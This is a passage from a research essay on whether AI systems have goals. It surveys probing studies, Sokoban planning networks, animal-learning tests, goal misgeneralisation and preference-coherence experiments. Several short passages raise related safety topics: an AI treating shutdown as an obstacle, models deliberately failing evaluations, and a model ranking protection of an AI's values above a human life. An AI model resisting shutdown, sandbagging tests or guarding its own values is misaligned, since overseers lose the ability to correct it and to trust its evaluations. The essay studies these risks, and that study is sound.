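On the small grids, when the probe's picture of the grid differed from the real one, the model's step usually suited the real grid, so the model must have had information that the probe missed. On the large grids, neither the probe's picture nor the real grid was better at predicting the model's step.

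Arghal and colleagues think the problem is that they reduced each blurred decoded map to a single position for the agent and a single position for the goal. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate positions, the model's steps fitted the decoded maps better than they fitted the real grid. But if a step counts as right when it fits any candidate, adding candidates can only raise the score, so part of that improvement would have appeared even if the maps had nothing to do with the model's choices.

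### Does the model use the map?

A probe can read information that the model never uses. The grid was in the prompt, so the activations would be expected to contain traces of it. The probe also read the map before the model wrote out its reasoning, and by the end of that reasoning the decoded map's accuracy had dropped from 75% to 60%. Over the same period, a different probe's accuracy at predicting the model's first step rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. That probe was much less accurate further ahead, and at best it predicted all of the first five steps correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The model may therefore have chosen its steps using a different picture of the grid from the one decoded earlier.

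To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers can copy activations from one run into another, a method called *patching*. Arghal and colleagues made pairs of grids that called for different steps and differed only in the position of the agent or the goal. They then copied activations between the two runs one layer, or stage of processing, at a time. The model's step did not change in any of the 456 attempts.

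Patching every layer at once changed the step only at the part of the prompt that contained the grid or immediately before the answer, and the map probe had read from neither place. Replacing every layer there is also much like giving the model the other grid, so it doesn't isolate the map. Patching single layers didn't change the step, but this doesn't prove that the model didn't use its map. The information may be spread over many layers, with the unpatched ones outweighing the patched one.

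Even if the model did use the map, that would show how it pictured the world but not whether it had the goal of reaching the goal square. The probe can locate that square because the prompt marks it, and a model that wasn't trying to reach it might represent it just as well. All the runs gave the model the same kind of goal, so they don't show what its activations would look like without one.

### Reading the goal itself

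Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect goal-directedness directly. They generated example policies in three ways. Some policies choose an action for each state at random. Others earn close to the maximum reward when random rewards are spread over all the states. The rest earn close to the maximum when only a few states have rewards, which takes more foresight because most steps earn nothing. They then trained a classifier to tell which method produced a policy. A policy's score is *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that it came from the more goal-directed of two methods, so a policy with *p* = 0.8 scores 4.

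In small invented worlds of ten states, the classifier's most useful clue was how often a policy stayed where it was. This clue caused problems in a game where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. Xu and Rivera took policies trained for the game and changed 70 to 80 of their actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifier rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. The ratings also did not change when they altered every action but kept the taxi standing still wherever it had done so before. They conclude that the classifier was measuring something other than goal-directedness, such as how often a policy stays put. An evaluator would need the classifier to detect this kind of damage.

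Xu and Rivera also tried the method on LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 language model far weaker than current ones. They trained copies of it on mathematics problems, correcting either every token (a word or piece of a word) or one random token in each text. Correcting only one token was meant to imitate an infrequent reward. A classifier could use the copies' activations to tell which training each had received, even when the copies had been trained on a different set of problems. So training leaves detectable traces, but there is no independent evidence that the copies with fewer corrections were more goal-directed. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they had no confirmed cases of goal-directedness to check their classifiers against.

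### Plans in networks that play Sokoban

The best evidence of this kind comes from much smaller systems. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets on a walled board, and a careless push can make the level impossible to finish. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in model of how boxes move. For each square of an 8 × 8 board, their probes predicted whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in which direction.

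The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given the board itself, so they were not just computing good moves from the position. Together, the predicted pushes formed routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that could not work, then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues also steered the network's behavior by altering its internal plans. Arghal and colleagues could not steer the language model by changing its map in a single layer.

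*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how such a network builds its plans. Certain groups of units store the direction in which a box will leave each square. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and negative values mark the obstacles.

An internal plan can explain behaviour that looks aimless. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, as if it had no goal yet. Over the first few steps, its internal plan, which predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead, grew longer and better. Pacing gave the network extra computation before it pushed a box.

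An investigator could use these plans to diagnose a failure. If the decoded route takes a box to a target but includes a push that can't work, the network was aiming at the target with a faulty plan. If the routes have no consistent destination, a missing goal becomes more likely. Bush and colleagues found flawed plans, including one that solved the level except for a single missing push.

Researchers can find plans inside the Sokoban networks partly because the networks are narrow. Each position in the network corresponds to a square on the board, and the researchers knew what a plan had to contain. A language model that handles email, code and medical questions has no such layout, and its goals could concern almost anything. The Sokoban networks still show that a system with no general capability can have an internal plan that organises its actions.

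### Is there a goal inside to find?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can find goals by looking inside a system, because different systems can pursue the same goal through entirely different mechanisms, and one system may use several. A probe trained on one system may therefore fail on another. This is a serious problem for a general detector of goals, and Xu and Rivera did not show that their classifier works across different types of model. The problem matters less for explaining why a particular system failed, since researchers can train a new probe for each system, as Bush and colleagues did for theirs.

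A further objection is that part of a goal may lie outside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Nothing in the mouse represents cheese, although it is after cheese. If this mouse runs to a yellow sponge, it may have wanted cheese and mistaken the sponge for it, or it may have wanted yellow things and found one. A probe that detects "yellow" cannot distinguish these explanations. The mouse's later behaviour might, because a mouse that wants cheese should lose interest in the sponge after biting it. For some systems there may be no definite answer, but an evaluator who knows that the mouse steers by colour could still predict that it will run to the next yellow sponge.

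Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights (the fixed numbers that training adjusts) which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. The result is narrower than that, because the tasks were simple sorting problems, and a network that sorts points into two classes hardly has a goal in the sense of an outcome it acts to bring about. The classifiers were also given only raw weights, whereas the Sokoban probes used activations from while the network was playing. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the result may be due to their choice of classifier, though both types they tried failed.

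Their last reason comes from recordings of mouse brains, which suggest that a mouse can reach a goal by tracking its progress through a task, without representing the goal itself. If so, a search for the goal would find nothing, but researchers can also look for progress, which is itself an internal state. Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to estimate the language model's distance from the goal. The estimates were off by about three steps on average, which is a large error because many of the routes were not much longer than that.

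Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to watch agents act in realistic simulations, without assuming that the agents have internal goals. Simulations let researchers observe an agent in more settings, and Bellot and colleagues prove that more settings can narrow down what an agent will do. But simulations cannot cover a change that nobody thought to simulate, and a failure in a simulation could still come from either a missing goal or a mistaken picture of the world.

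A more decisive experiment would change the model's picture of the grid and its goal separately. Researchers could keep the grid the same and instruct the model to go to a different square, which should change its plan but not its map of the walls. They could then change only its internal record of where the target is. If the model went to the false position, this would show that it was using the record and that a mistaken picture can cause this kind of failure. For language models, the experiment depends on finding where to intervene, which Arghal and colleagues leave to future work.

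## Which tests tell a narrow goal from general competence?

Experimenters can also learn about a system's goal without looking inside it, by changing one part of its task and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won’t Go Away*, explain why watching an animal in its usual surroundings isn't enough. Evolution has fitted the animal's behaviour to those surroundings, so even a fixed reaction looks rational there. Observers can distinguish a reaction from a choice only when an act no longer has its usual result. Training fits an AI system to its usual tasks in a similar way, so experimenters need to change those tasks too.

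A *narrow goal* is one that concerns a single domain, such as chess. How many domains a system can handle can vary separately from how steadily it pursues an outcome. The Sokoban networks play only one game, yet they form plans for it. A language model may answer questions in dozens of fields and still drop a task at the first distraction.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale for how steadily an AI system keeps to a goal. The scale is part of FIT-Eval, Chiappetta and Mahari's protocol for estimating how far a system acts with purpose. A system at level 0 only reacts. At level 1 it can restate a goal but is easy to redirect, at level 2 it keeps the goal within a single context, and at level 3 it keeps the goal through distractions. None of these levels depends on how broad the system's knowledge is. The scale suits language models better than narrow systems, though, because a chess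 program cannot restate a goal but still pursues the same one for a whole game.

A system with wide abilities can also have very small aims. An essay from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses the word "motivation" for a pattern in an AI system that favours actions expected to lead to a certain result. One example is a motivation for code to have a closing bracket after an opening one. The essay uses motivations to predict what a system will do, and makes no claim about the mechanism behind them.

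### Blocking the usual route

Suppose a rat starts in the south arm of a maze shaped like a plus sign and learns to find food in the east arm by turning right. It may have learned where the food is, or only to turn right. To find out which, the experimenter starts it in the north arm. A rat that learned the place now turns left to reach the food, while one that learned the turn goes right and ends up in the empty west arm. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes the rat that turns left as using a mental map to steer towards the goal, and the one that turns right as having a habit.

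The test works only if the rat recognises the maze from its new starting point and can work out a different turn. A rat that goes the wrong way may want the food just as much but be lost. The correct turn does not prove that the rat is after food either, because it could have a habit of going to the east arm. Experimenters can check this by making the food unattractive and testing the rat again.

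Everitt and colleagues' experiments with a falling tower and Arghal and colleagues' with rotated grids are versions of this test for language models. In each, the goal stays the same and the model has to reach it by different actions. An evaluator should choose an obstacle that the system can get around when asked to do only that. Otherwise, a failure may show only that the detour was too hard. Persistence alone is not enough evidence of a goal. A fly that keeps hitting a closed window is persistent, but trying the open window beside it would be better evidence of a goal.

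Evaluators can also put pressure on a system to depart from its goal. *Technical Report* (2025), on goal drift in language model agents, describes simulations in which agents managed a share portfolio and had to switch between goals, such as high profits and low emissions. At the end, the researchers examined each agent's stated goal. Where switching was the only pressure, agents that no longer stated their original goal almost always stated a mixture, such as a balance of profitable and low-emission shares. Only GPT-4o mini, a small model, ever stated the competing goal alone. A test that recorded only whether an agent had kept or lost its goal would miss these mixtures. But statements are weaker evidence than actions, because an agent may just be summarising all its instructions.

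### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists who study animal learning use a more direct test, called *outcome devaluation*, to tell a goal from a habit. They train an animal to obtain something, make that thing less desirable, and see whether the animal still works for it.

*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a recent version. Mice learned to press a lever for one flavour of Ensure, a nutritional drink. Before one test with the lever, they had 45 minutes to drink that flavour, and before another they drank a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking their fill of the flavour the lever had delivered. They had drunk about the same amount before both tests, so fullness alone doesn't explain the difference. The lever gave no drink during either test, so the mice couldn't learn there that pressing it now brought something they didn't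 want. They had to combine what they remembered about the lever with how much they wanted the drink now.

A second test, *contingency degradation*, breaks the link between the act and the outcome. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, a review of research on goal-directed behaviour, describes the usual procedure. Once the animal has learned to press a lever for food, the experimenter also delivers the food when it doesn't press. The food is as good as ever, but pressing no longer affects whether the animal gets it. If the animal presses less, its pressing depended on what it had learned about the lever's effect.

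In 1990, Heyes and Dickinson proposed using tests like devaluation and contingency degradation to decide whether an animal acts from a belief and a desire. Devaluation changes the animal's desire for the outcome, and contingency degradation changes its belief that the action causes the outcome.

Rats can lose this sensitivity without losing any skill. After extended training, they keep pressing for food they no longer want. Dickinson concludes that "the same activity can be either an action or a habit", depending on how the animal was trained. He attributes the change to the rat no longer noticing, once its pressing has become regular, that pressing more or less alters how much food it gets, rather than to the amount of training itself. Rats also formed habits after little training if the amount of food depended only loosely on how fast they pressed. An overtrained rat may press the lever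 faster and more smoothly than a beginner, so judging its goal by its skill would lead to the wrong conclusion.

A system can fail these tests for reasons other than lacking a goal. Heyes and Dickinson describe an experimenter who switches rats from hunger to thirst and expects this to change how hard they press a lever for sugar water. It does so only if the rats have already tasted both sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, they don't know how much sugar water is worth to them when they're thirsty. An experimenter who saw no change might wrongly conclude that no desire guided their pressing.

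Heyes and Dickinson think some results count strongly against a goal. In one experiment, a pigeon had learned that a small visual signal came before food, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenter then arranged for each peck to cancel the food. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, so the food returned, and then it started pecking again, going through this cycle twice in 40 trials. The critics Allen and Bekoff suggested that such an animal might reasonably keep a mistaken belief, because approaching the food seems to work now and then. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the pigeon resumed pecking because *not* pecking had worked. If it had been acting on a belief about how to get food, getting food by holding back should have made it hold back more.

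A failed test is still weaker evidence than a passed one. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, point out that these tests can confirm that an action is goal-directed, but researchers have had no equally good way to confirm a habit. To develop one, they trained rats to respond differently to two signals, with both responses earning the same food. After the food lost its value, the rats continued to give each signal its own response, which suggested that the signals were controlling the responses. Testing people is harder. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, found that breaking the link between act and outcome did not reveal habits in their participants. Earlier researchers had struggled to show that long training turns people's goal-directed actions into habits.

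An action can also be partly a habit. In a later account, quoted in lecture slides headed *minor action puzzle*, Dickinson says his rats pressed less for devalued food but did not stop completely. He suspected that the remaining presses were habitual. GPT-OSS-20B's occasional detours to the useless key in Arghal and colleagues' grids may have a similar explanation.

An evaluator could test an office agent in the same way. Suppose someone asks it to collect hotel prices for a conference, and an email cancelling the conference arrives halfway through. If the agent stops, or asks whether the prices are still needed, it was probably treating them as a means to something else. If it carries on, it may not have connected the email with its task, or it may be obeying the literal instruction. The evaluator should test separately whether the agent can work out that the prices are now useless.

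### Moving the goal away from its cues

A system can learn a different goal from the one its developers reward, and the difference may not appear until the environment changes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game. A character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and collecting it earned the only reward. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The trained agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

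Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation* and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They expect goal misgeneralisation when training is varied enough to teach a robust skill, but something else, such as the right-hand end of the level, always coincides with the reward. A developer who looked only at whether the agent could finish levels in training would have no reason to suspect that it had learned the wrong goal.

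The remedy in CoinRun was to separate the coin from the end of the level during training. The agent pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level later found them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that continued to learn, without further reward, in levels where the coin had moved. These results suggest that an agent needs to encounter the coin and the end of the level in different places, not necessarily that it needs greater skill.

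The test compares particular descriptions of a goal, so it can fail to rule out others. The CoinRun agent might have been heading right, or heading for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it and kept going in all 114 cases. The *critic*, a separate part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimate just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The part that chose the moves and the part that estimated reward had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, and someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

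It is also debatable whether running right is a goal, because an agent that habitually moved right and was good at avoiding obstacles would do the same. A maze experiment gives better evidence of a mistaken goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner, even though every maze had a different layout and needed a different route. The agent found new routes, as in the first test, but used them to reach an outcome that its developers had not intended.

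Two more of their experiments tested which goal an agent learns. One agent was trained to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour influenced its choice more than shape did. Another agent was rewarded for opening chests with keys and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although at least half of them were useless. This resembles a devaluation test, because the extra keys have no value once there are no chests left to open.

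To run such a test, evaluators have to know which cues went together in training. The CoinRun researchers knew because they had placed the coin themselves. Nobody has a list of such cues for a language model trained on a large part of the internet, so evaluators have to guess which ones to separate.

### Comparing a goal with a simple rule

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a test that requires no change to the task. They compare two ways of predicting a system from its past behaviour. An *agent* model predicts that the system will act to reach some goal, and a *device* model predicts each action by applying a rule to what the system has just encountered. MacDermott and colleagues' measure instead compares predictions based on a goal with random guessing, so it doesn't test whether a simple rule would predict the behaviour better.

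Their system moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. The device models use only the type of cell in front of the system and its last move. With six types of cell and four possible moves, that makes 24 situations, and a rule can assign any of four moves to each. There are 4²⁴ such rules, or about 3 × 10¹⁴. The agent models assume that the system wants one of the balloons and takes a best move towards it most of the time. Both sets of models allow for errors, and the calculation averages over different rates of error. If agent and device are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

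P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability that the agent models together gave to the observed moves, and M_d is the probability that the device models gave to them. The results of Orseau and colleagues imply these odds:

| What the system did | Better description | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
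| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon that was 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The slow route is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one because its balloon was hard to reach. A simple rule would rarely get there, even by a route almost twice as long as necessary. This supports the view that a system can pursue a goal badly. The random walk shows that "device" can be a misleading label, since neither set of models predicted it well and the device models were only slightly better.

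The result also depends on which goals the observer considers. In another run, the system headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The agent models predicted this far better than the device models if they allowed the goal to change, but worse if they didn't. An observer who didn't consider the system's real goal could likewise mistake an agent for a device.

Langosco and colleagues used this method to check their distinction. They simulated one system that navigates to where its goal used to be, and another that has memorised a single route and moves at random when it starts elsewhere. The method gave the first system a probability of over 99.9% of being an agent, and the second about 7%. They add that the calculation soon becomes impractical for larger systems, and that it's hard to draw up a sensible list of possible goals.

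Orseau and colleagues also discuss AlphaGo's *policy network*, the part of the Go program that can choose a move from the position without searching ahead. The network only reacts to the board, but its rule is a huge list of numbers, while the description "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well. By this standard, treating the network as an agent is natural. A different definition of success could lead to a different conclusion.

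### Paying a chess system to lose

*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play noughts and crosses equally well, one by searching through the possible moves and the other by looking up replies in a table. If the rules change so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the searching program plays the new game perfectly, but the program using the table would lose to almost anyone.

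The same test works in chess. Suppose we train a network to copy the weak program from the first section, which looks two half-moves ahead, until both choose the same move in every position. They are then equally skilled. Now suppose they reach a position with three possible moves. The first gives checkmate (payoff 1), the second keeps the game level (0), and the third lets the opponent give checkmate (−1), so both choose the first.

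The evaluator now reverses the payoff, so that a win scores −1 and a loss scores +1, while the opponent still plays to win. The searching program reads the new payoff, calculates that the third move leads to its own defeat, and plays that move. The network receives only the board as input, so it plays the checkmate as before and loses a point.

Even the searching program needs an accurate model of its opponent. Chess programs normally assume that the opponent's goal is the opposite of their own. If this one kept that assumption, it would predict that the opponent would refuse the checkmate, and it might find no advantage in the third move. Its failure would then come from a false assumption rather than the lack of a goal.

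The test shows that the payoff guides the searching program's choices but not the network's. It doesn't show that the network has no goal. A person who plays chess for pride might also keep winning if someone offered money for losing, because money was never the goal. The Sokoban networks are an even closer comparison, because they have internal plans but would still fail a reversed-payoff test. If pushing boxes onto targets suddenly lost points, they would keep doing it until someone retrained them, because their input doesn't include the points.

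To distinguish a fixed goal from a habit, the evaluator should keep winning as the aim and change what winning requires. The chess network cannot read new rules, but the evaluator can give it positions unlike those in its training. If the network finds good moves there, it has learned more than a list of replies. If it plays moves that only made sense in the old positions, a habit is the better explanation. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) borrows a definition from Kenton and colleagues that makes a related allowance. It counts systems as agents if they would change their behaviour if they were *aware* that their decisions had different effects. The network can never be aware of a change in the payoff, so its failure to respond may come from a limit of its inputs.

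Retraining the network with the reversed payoff would make it lose, but only the training process would be responding to the payoff. The finished network would still respond only to the board. A comment on *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* makes the same point about the table for noughts and crosses, which need not contain the goal somebody had in making it.

The forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* argues that even a strong chess program isn't trying to win, because it doesn't protest when its opponent makes an illegal move, bait weak opponents into mistakes, or look for more games to win. But the post accepts that the program optimises winning, or something close to it, among legal moves, which is enough for a narrow goal. The missing behaviour would be evidence against a wider goal, such as winning as many games as possible, but the program cannot represent a future game or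 an angry opponent.

An evaluator can instruct a language model playing chess that losing is now rewarded. If the model continues to play strong moves, it may be repeating patterns from the many games in its training data, or it may not know how to lose deliberately. The evaluator can ask it to find a move that gives immediate checkmate. If it can find one but doesn't play it when losing is rewarded, lack of skill probably isn't why. If it starts to lose, it has adopted the goal it was given, but the evaluator has learned little about whether it has goals of its own. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns that a system with other goals might behave as intended, or deliberately fail a test, because doing so serves those goals.

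In the table, the fourth column lists abilities that an evaluator should check separately before treating a failure as evidence against a goal.

| Test | What the evaluator changes | Result that counts for a goal | Capability it presupposes | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New route or obstacle | The path to the outcome | The system reaches it another way | Noticing the change and finding a detour | Why the system wants the outcome |
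| Distraction or competing goal | The pressures on the system | It returns to the original goal | Keeping track of the task | Whether the goal is given or its own |
| Outcome devaluation | The value of the outcome | It stops working for it | Knowing the new value and recalling what the act produces | That a system which carries on has only a habit |
| Contingency degradation | Whether the act affects the outcome | It acts less often | Learning that the act makes no difference | Whether it wants the outcome for its own sake |
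| Moving the goal away from its cues | Where the rewarded thing is | It follows the thing and not the cue | Recognising the thing in a new place | Which of the untested descriptions of the goal is right |
| Agent or device | Nothing, only the model used for prediction | A goal predicts behaviour better than a simple rule | Enough skill for its moves to favour the goal | A goal missing from the observer's list |
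| Reversed payoff | Whether success or failure pays | It starts to aim for the opposite result | Reading the payoff and knowing how to fail | Whether a system that doesn't adapt has a fixed goal or a habit |

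## Does more capability bring more goals?

A system does not need general capability to have a goal, since the tests in the previous section can reveal one in a system that does only one thing. Systems might still acquire goals as they become more capable. Some researchers think this is almost unavoidable, while others think even the most capable AI agents have no goals of their own.

### Staying on course through a long task

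The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that a system can't succeed at long, difficult tasks without wanting something, in a behavioural sense of "wanting". A system working on a large engineering project observes only part of the world, and events keep disrupting its plans. It would rarely finish if each setback sent it after a different target, so a system that does finish must keep returning to the same one. This is all Soares means by wanting, and he makes no claim about what happens inside the system. In this sense, we might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in.

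Suppose a task contains 100 setbacks, and a system must return to its target after every one to finish. A system that does so 90% of the time will finish about 3 tasks in 100,000, while one that does so 99% of the time will finish about 37 in 100. Regular success at such tasks is therefore strong evidence of persistence, one of the usual marks of a goal.

Soares also treats AI systems' trouble with long tasks and their apparent lack of desires as more or less the same fact. But failure at a long task is poor evidence that a system has no goal, even though success is good evidence that it has one. An agent may return to its target after every setback and still fail because it doesn't know how to fix the last one. Skill also doesn't guarantee that a system will fully apply itself to a goal. In Everitt and colleagues' block experiments, some models built very skilfully but used a smaller share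 of their ability than others did.

The argument also leaves open whether the goal belongs to a single model call or to the whole system. A series of short calls to a language model can complete a long project if each call reads and updates a shared plan. The system then keeps to a target throughout the project, although no single call does so for long.

Soares expects a capable AI system to have a mix of aims that went together with success in training, which need not be the aims its developers intended. He compares this to human evolution. Early humans wanted good food, warmth and the admiration of friends, but because evolution selected them for leaving descendants, an observer might have concluded that this was their aim. The difference became obvious when their descendants invented birth control. An AI system that is good at getting round obstacles may treat an attempt to shut it down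 as one more obstacle. Langosco and colleagues' game-playing agent, which ran past the coin to the end of the level, shows on a small scale that training can produce a competent system with an unintended target, but not how often this happens in larger systems.

### Clean and messy goals

If a capable system does have goals, they may not be a separate part of it. Carlsmith, in his report *Scheming AIs*, calls goal-directedness *clean* if the system's thinking divides into a "goal slot" and an engine that pursues whatever the slot contains. The chess program that searches is a clear example, since a programmer can reverse its scoring rule without changing the search. Goal-directedness is *messy* if it comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and local rules of thumb, in which goals are hard to separate from beliefs and skills. Carlsmith thinks people are somewhere in between. They can work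 out how to do a task they have never done before, but they also grab a biscuit because they walked past the jar.

More capability could make a system more or less goal-directed, depending partly on whether it gets better at handling many unfamiliar tasks or at performing familiar ones fast. Explicit reasoning about means and ends helps with the first, and rules of thumb help with the second. In Carlsmith's example, a bond trader with well-trained instincts will often do better than a colleague who reasons through every trade, although the same instincts would fail in another market. Similarly, as the overtrained rats in the previous section became practised at pressing a lever, their pressing became less sensitive to its outcome.

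Messy goals make it harder to judge a system's capability separately from its goals. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob cares deeply about animals and wants the job so he can donate his wages to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Bob would probably do the job worse, however hard he tried, because he would be gentler with the animals and distracted by horror. An evaluator who saw only the results might conclude that Bob lacked skill.

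Messy goals also make predictions about a system's successor less certain. Developers could make a system with a clean goal more capable and expect the new version to pursue the same goal, but if the goals are messy, the training that adds skill may also change what the system pursues. For this reason, Carlsmith is wary of describing a system's goals too neatly. A model that seems goal-directed on familiar tasks may behave in new circumstances in ways that no single goal would predict.

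### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, provide the best-known evidence that something like values grows with capability. They presented 23 language models with pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked which the model would prefer. They then fitted a *utility* to each outcome, a number for how much the model seems to value it. Since models don't always give the same answer, the utility is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is

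P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ converts the size of the gap into a probability between 0 and 1. If the fitted utilities predict the model's choices well, its preferences are coherent in the sense that they fit a single ranking.

Utility functions fitted the preferences of larger models more closely. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*, became rarer as scores rose on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Larger models also valued intermediate situations more consistently according to the outcomes those situations were likely to lead to. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest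 fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Fewer cycles may only mean that a model answers more reliably. Suppose two models rank three outcomes in the same order, but each answer has an independent probability *e* of being wrong because the model misreads the question or picks the wrong letter. The chance of a cycle is then *e*(1 − *e*). A model with a 10% error rate produces cycles in 9% of triples, and one with a 1% error rate produces them in about 1%. The second model looks far more coherent, even though both have the same preferences. On the evidence view, greater capability may have made an existing ranking easier to see instead of creating it.

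### Climbing a ladder of outcomes

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a harder test. They turned each of 100 outcomes into a "ladder" of seven versions, from least to most desirable. An invented example is a series of laws that protect a religious minority more and more fully. They had models choose between each version and each of 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model that prefers a weak law to an unrelated outcome should not prefer that outcome to a stronger law. For each ladder and unrelated outcome, a model passes if it never chooses a better version less often than a worse one.

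Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of comparisons passed on average, although models nearly always picked the better version when they saw two versions of the same ladder side by side. Coherence did not simply increase with size among three models from the same family:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
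| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Time to reason helped all three models, and the smallest did better with reasoning than the largest did without it. Ministral-3B, which has only three billion parameters, passed 58.2% of comparisons without reasoning, about the same share as the full GPT-5.4 passed with reasoning.

The test is strict because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If the six steps were independent, an average pass rate of 59.5% would mean each step was in the right order about 92% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues also found that a version's place on the ladder helped predict the models' choices, so the models were far from choosing at random.

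A model can also pass the test without responding to the ladder at all. If it always chose the unrelated outcome, its curve would be flat, and a flat curve passes because it never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning, but its curves were noticeably flat, and only 58.0% of them showed a statistically reliable trend. GPT-5.4 nano without reasoning had the lowest score of the three GPT-5.4 models, yet 86.1% of its curves showed a reliable trend. A flat curve may be sensible if the unrelated outcome matters much more than any version on the ladder, but it is little evidence of coherent values.

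These results show that a good fit to pairs of outcomes can hide many local contradictions, and that greater size does not reliably remove them. They do not refute the trend found by Mazeika and colleagues, who compared models over a much wider range of ability. Even the smallest GPT-5.4 model is already fairly capable. Ajayi and colleagues also note that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

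### Preferences that change with the task

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether a model keeps the same preferences while doing different tasks. Five models chose between 50 outcomes, either with no setting or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of outcomes was similar across settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also changed, and for the median pair it was 2.47 times as high in one setting as in another.

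Trhlik and colleagues compared each outcome's rank between pairs of settings and found that the most capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the least stable rankings. Its ranks differed significantly in 33.0% of comparisons, compared with 12.0% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. For six of seven world regions, Claude ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in that region when the setting was a school essay, but it did so for none of them when there was no setting.

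A capable model may vary more because it is better at judging what each kind of text calls for. An actor who argues for different things in different plays doesn't have incoherent values. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what the user expects. Either way, an evaluator shouldn't assume that a ranking measured in one setting is a goal the model has in every setting.

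A goal also has to affect what the system does. When Zhou and Ackerman repeated the procedure with seven models, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, so the rankings were highly coherent. Yet the models wrote no better for outcomes they ranked high. Even when 1,000 human lives were at stake, their work was no better than with nothing at stake, and letting them reason before writing essays did not help. Other kinds of behaviour may follow preferences more closely. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed effects or none on how well they did tasks. Coherent preferences are therefore a reason to look for a goal in a particular kind of behaviour, but they are not enough to establish one.

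### Systematic and random errors

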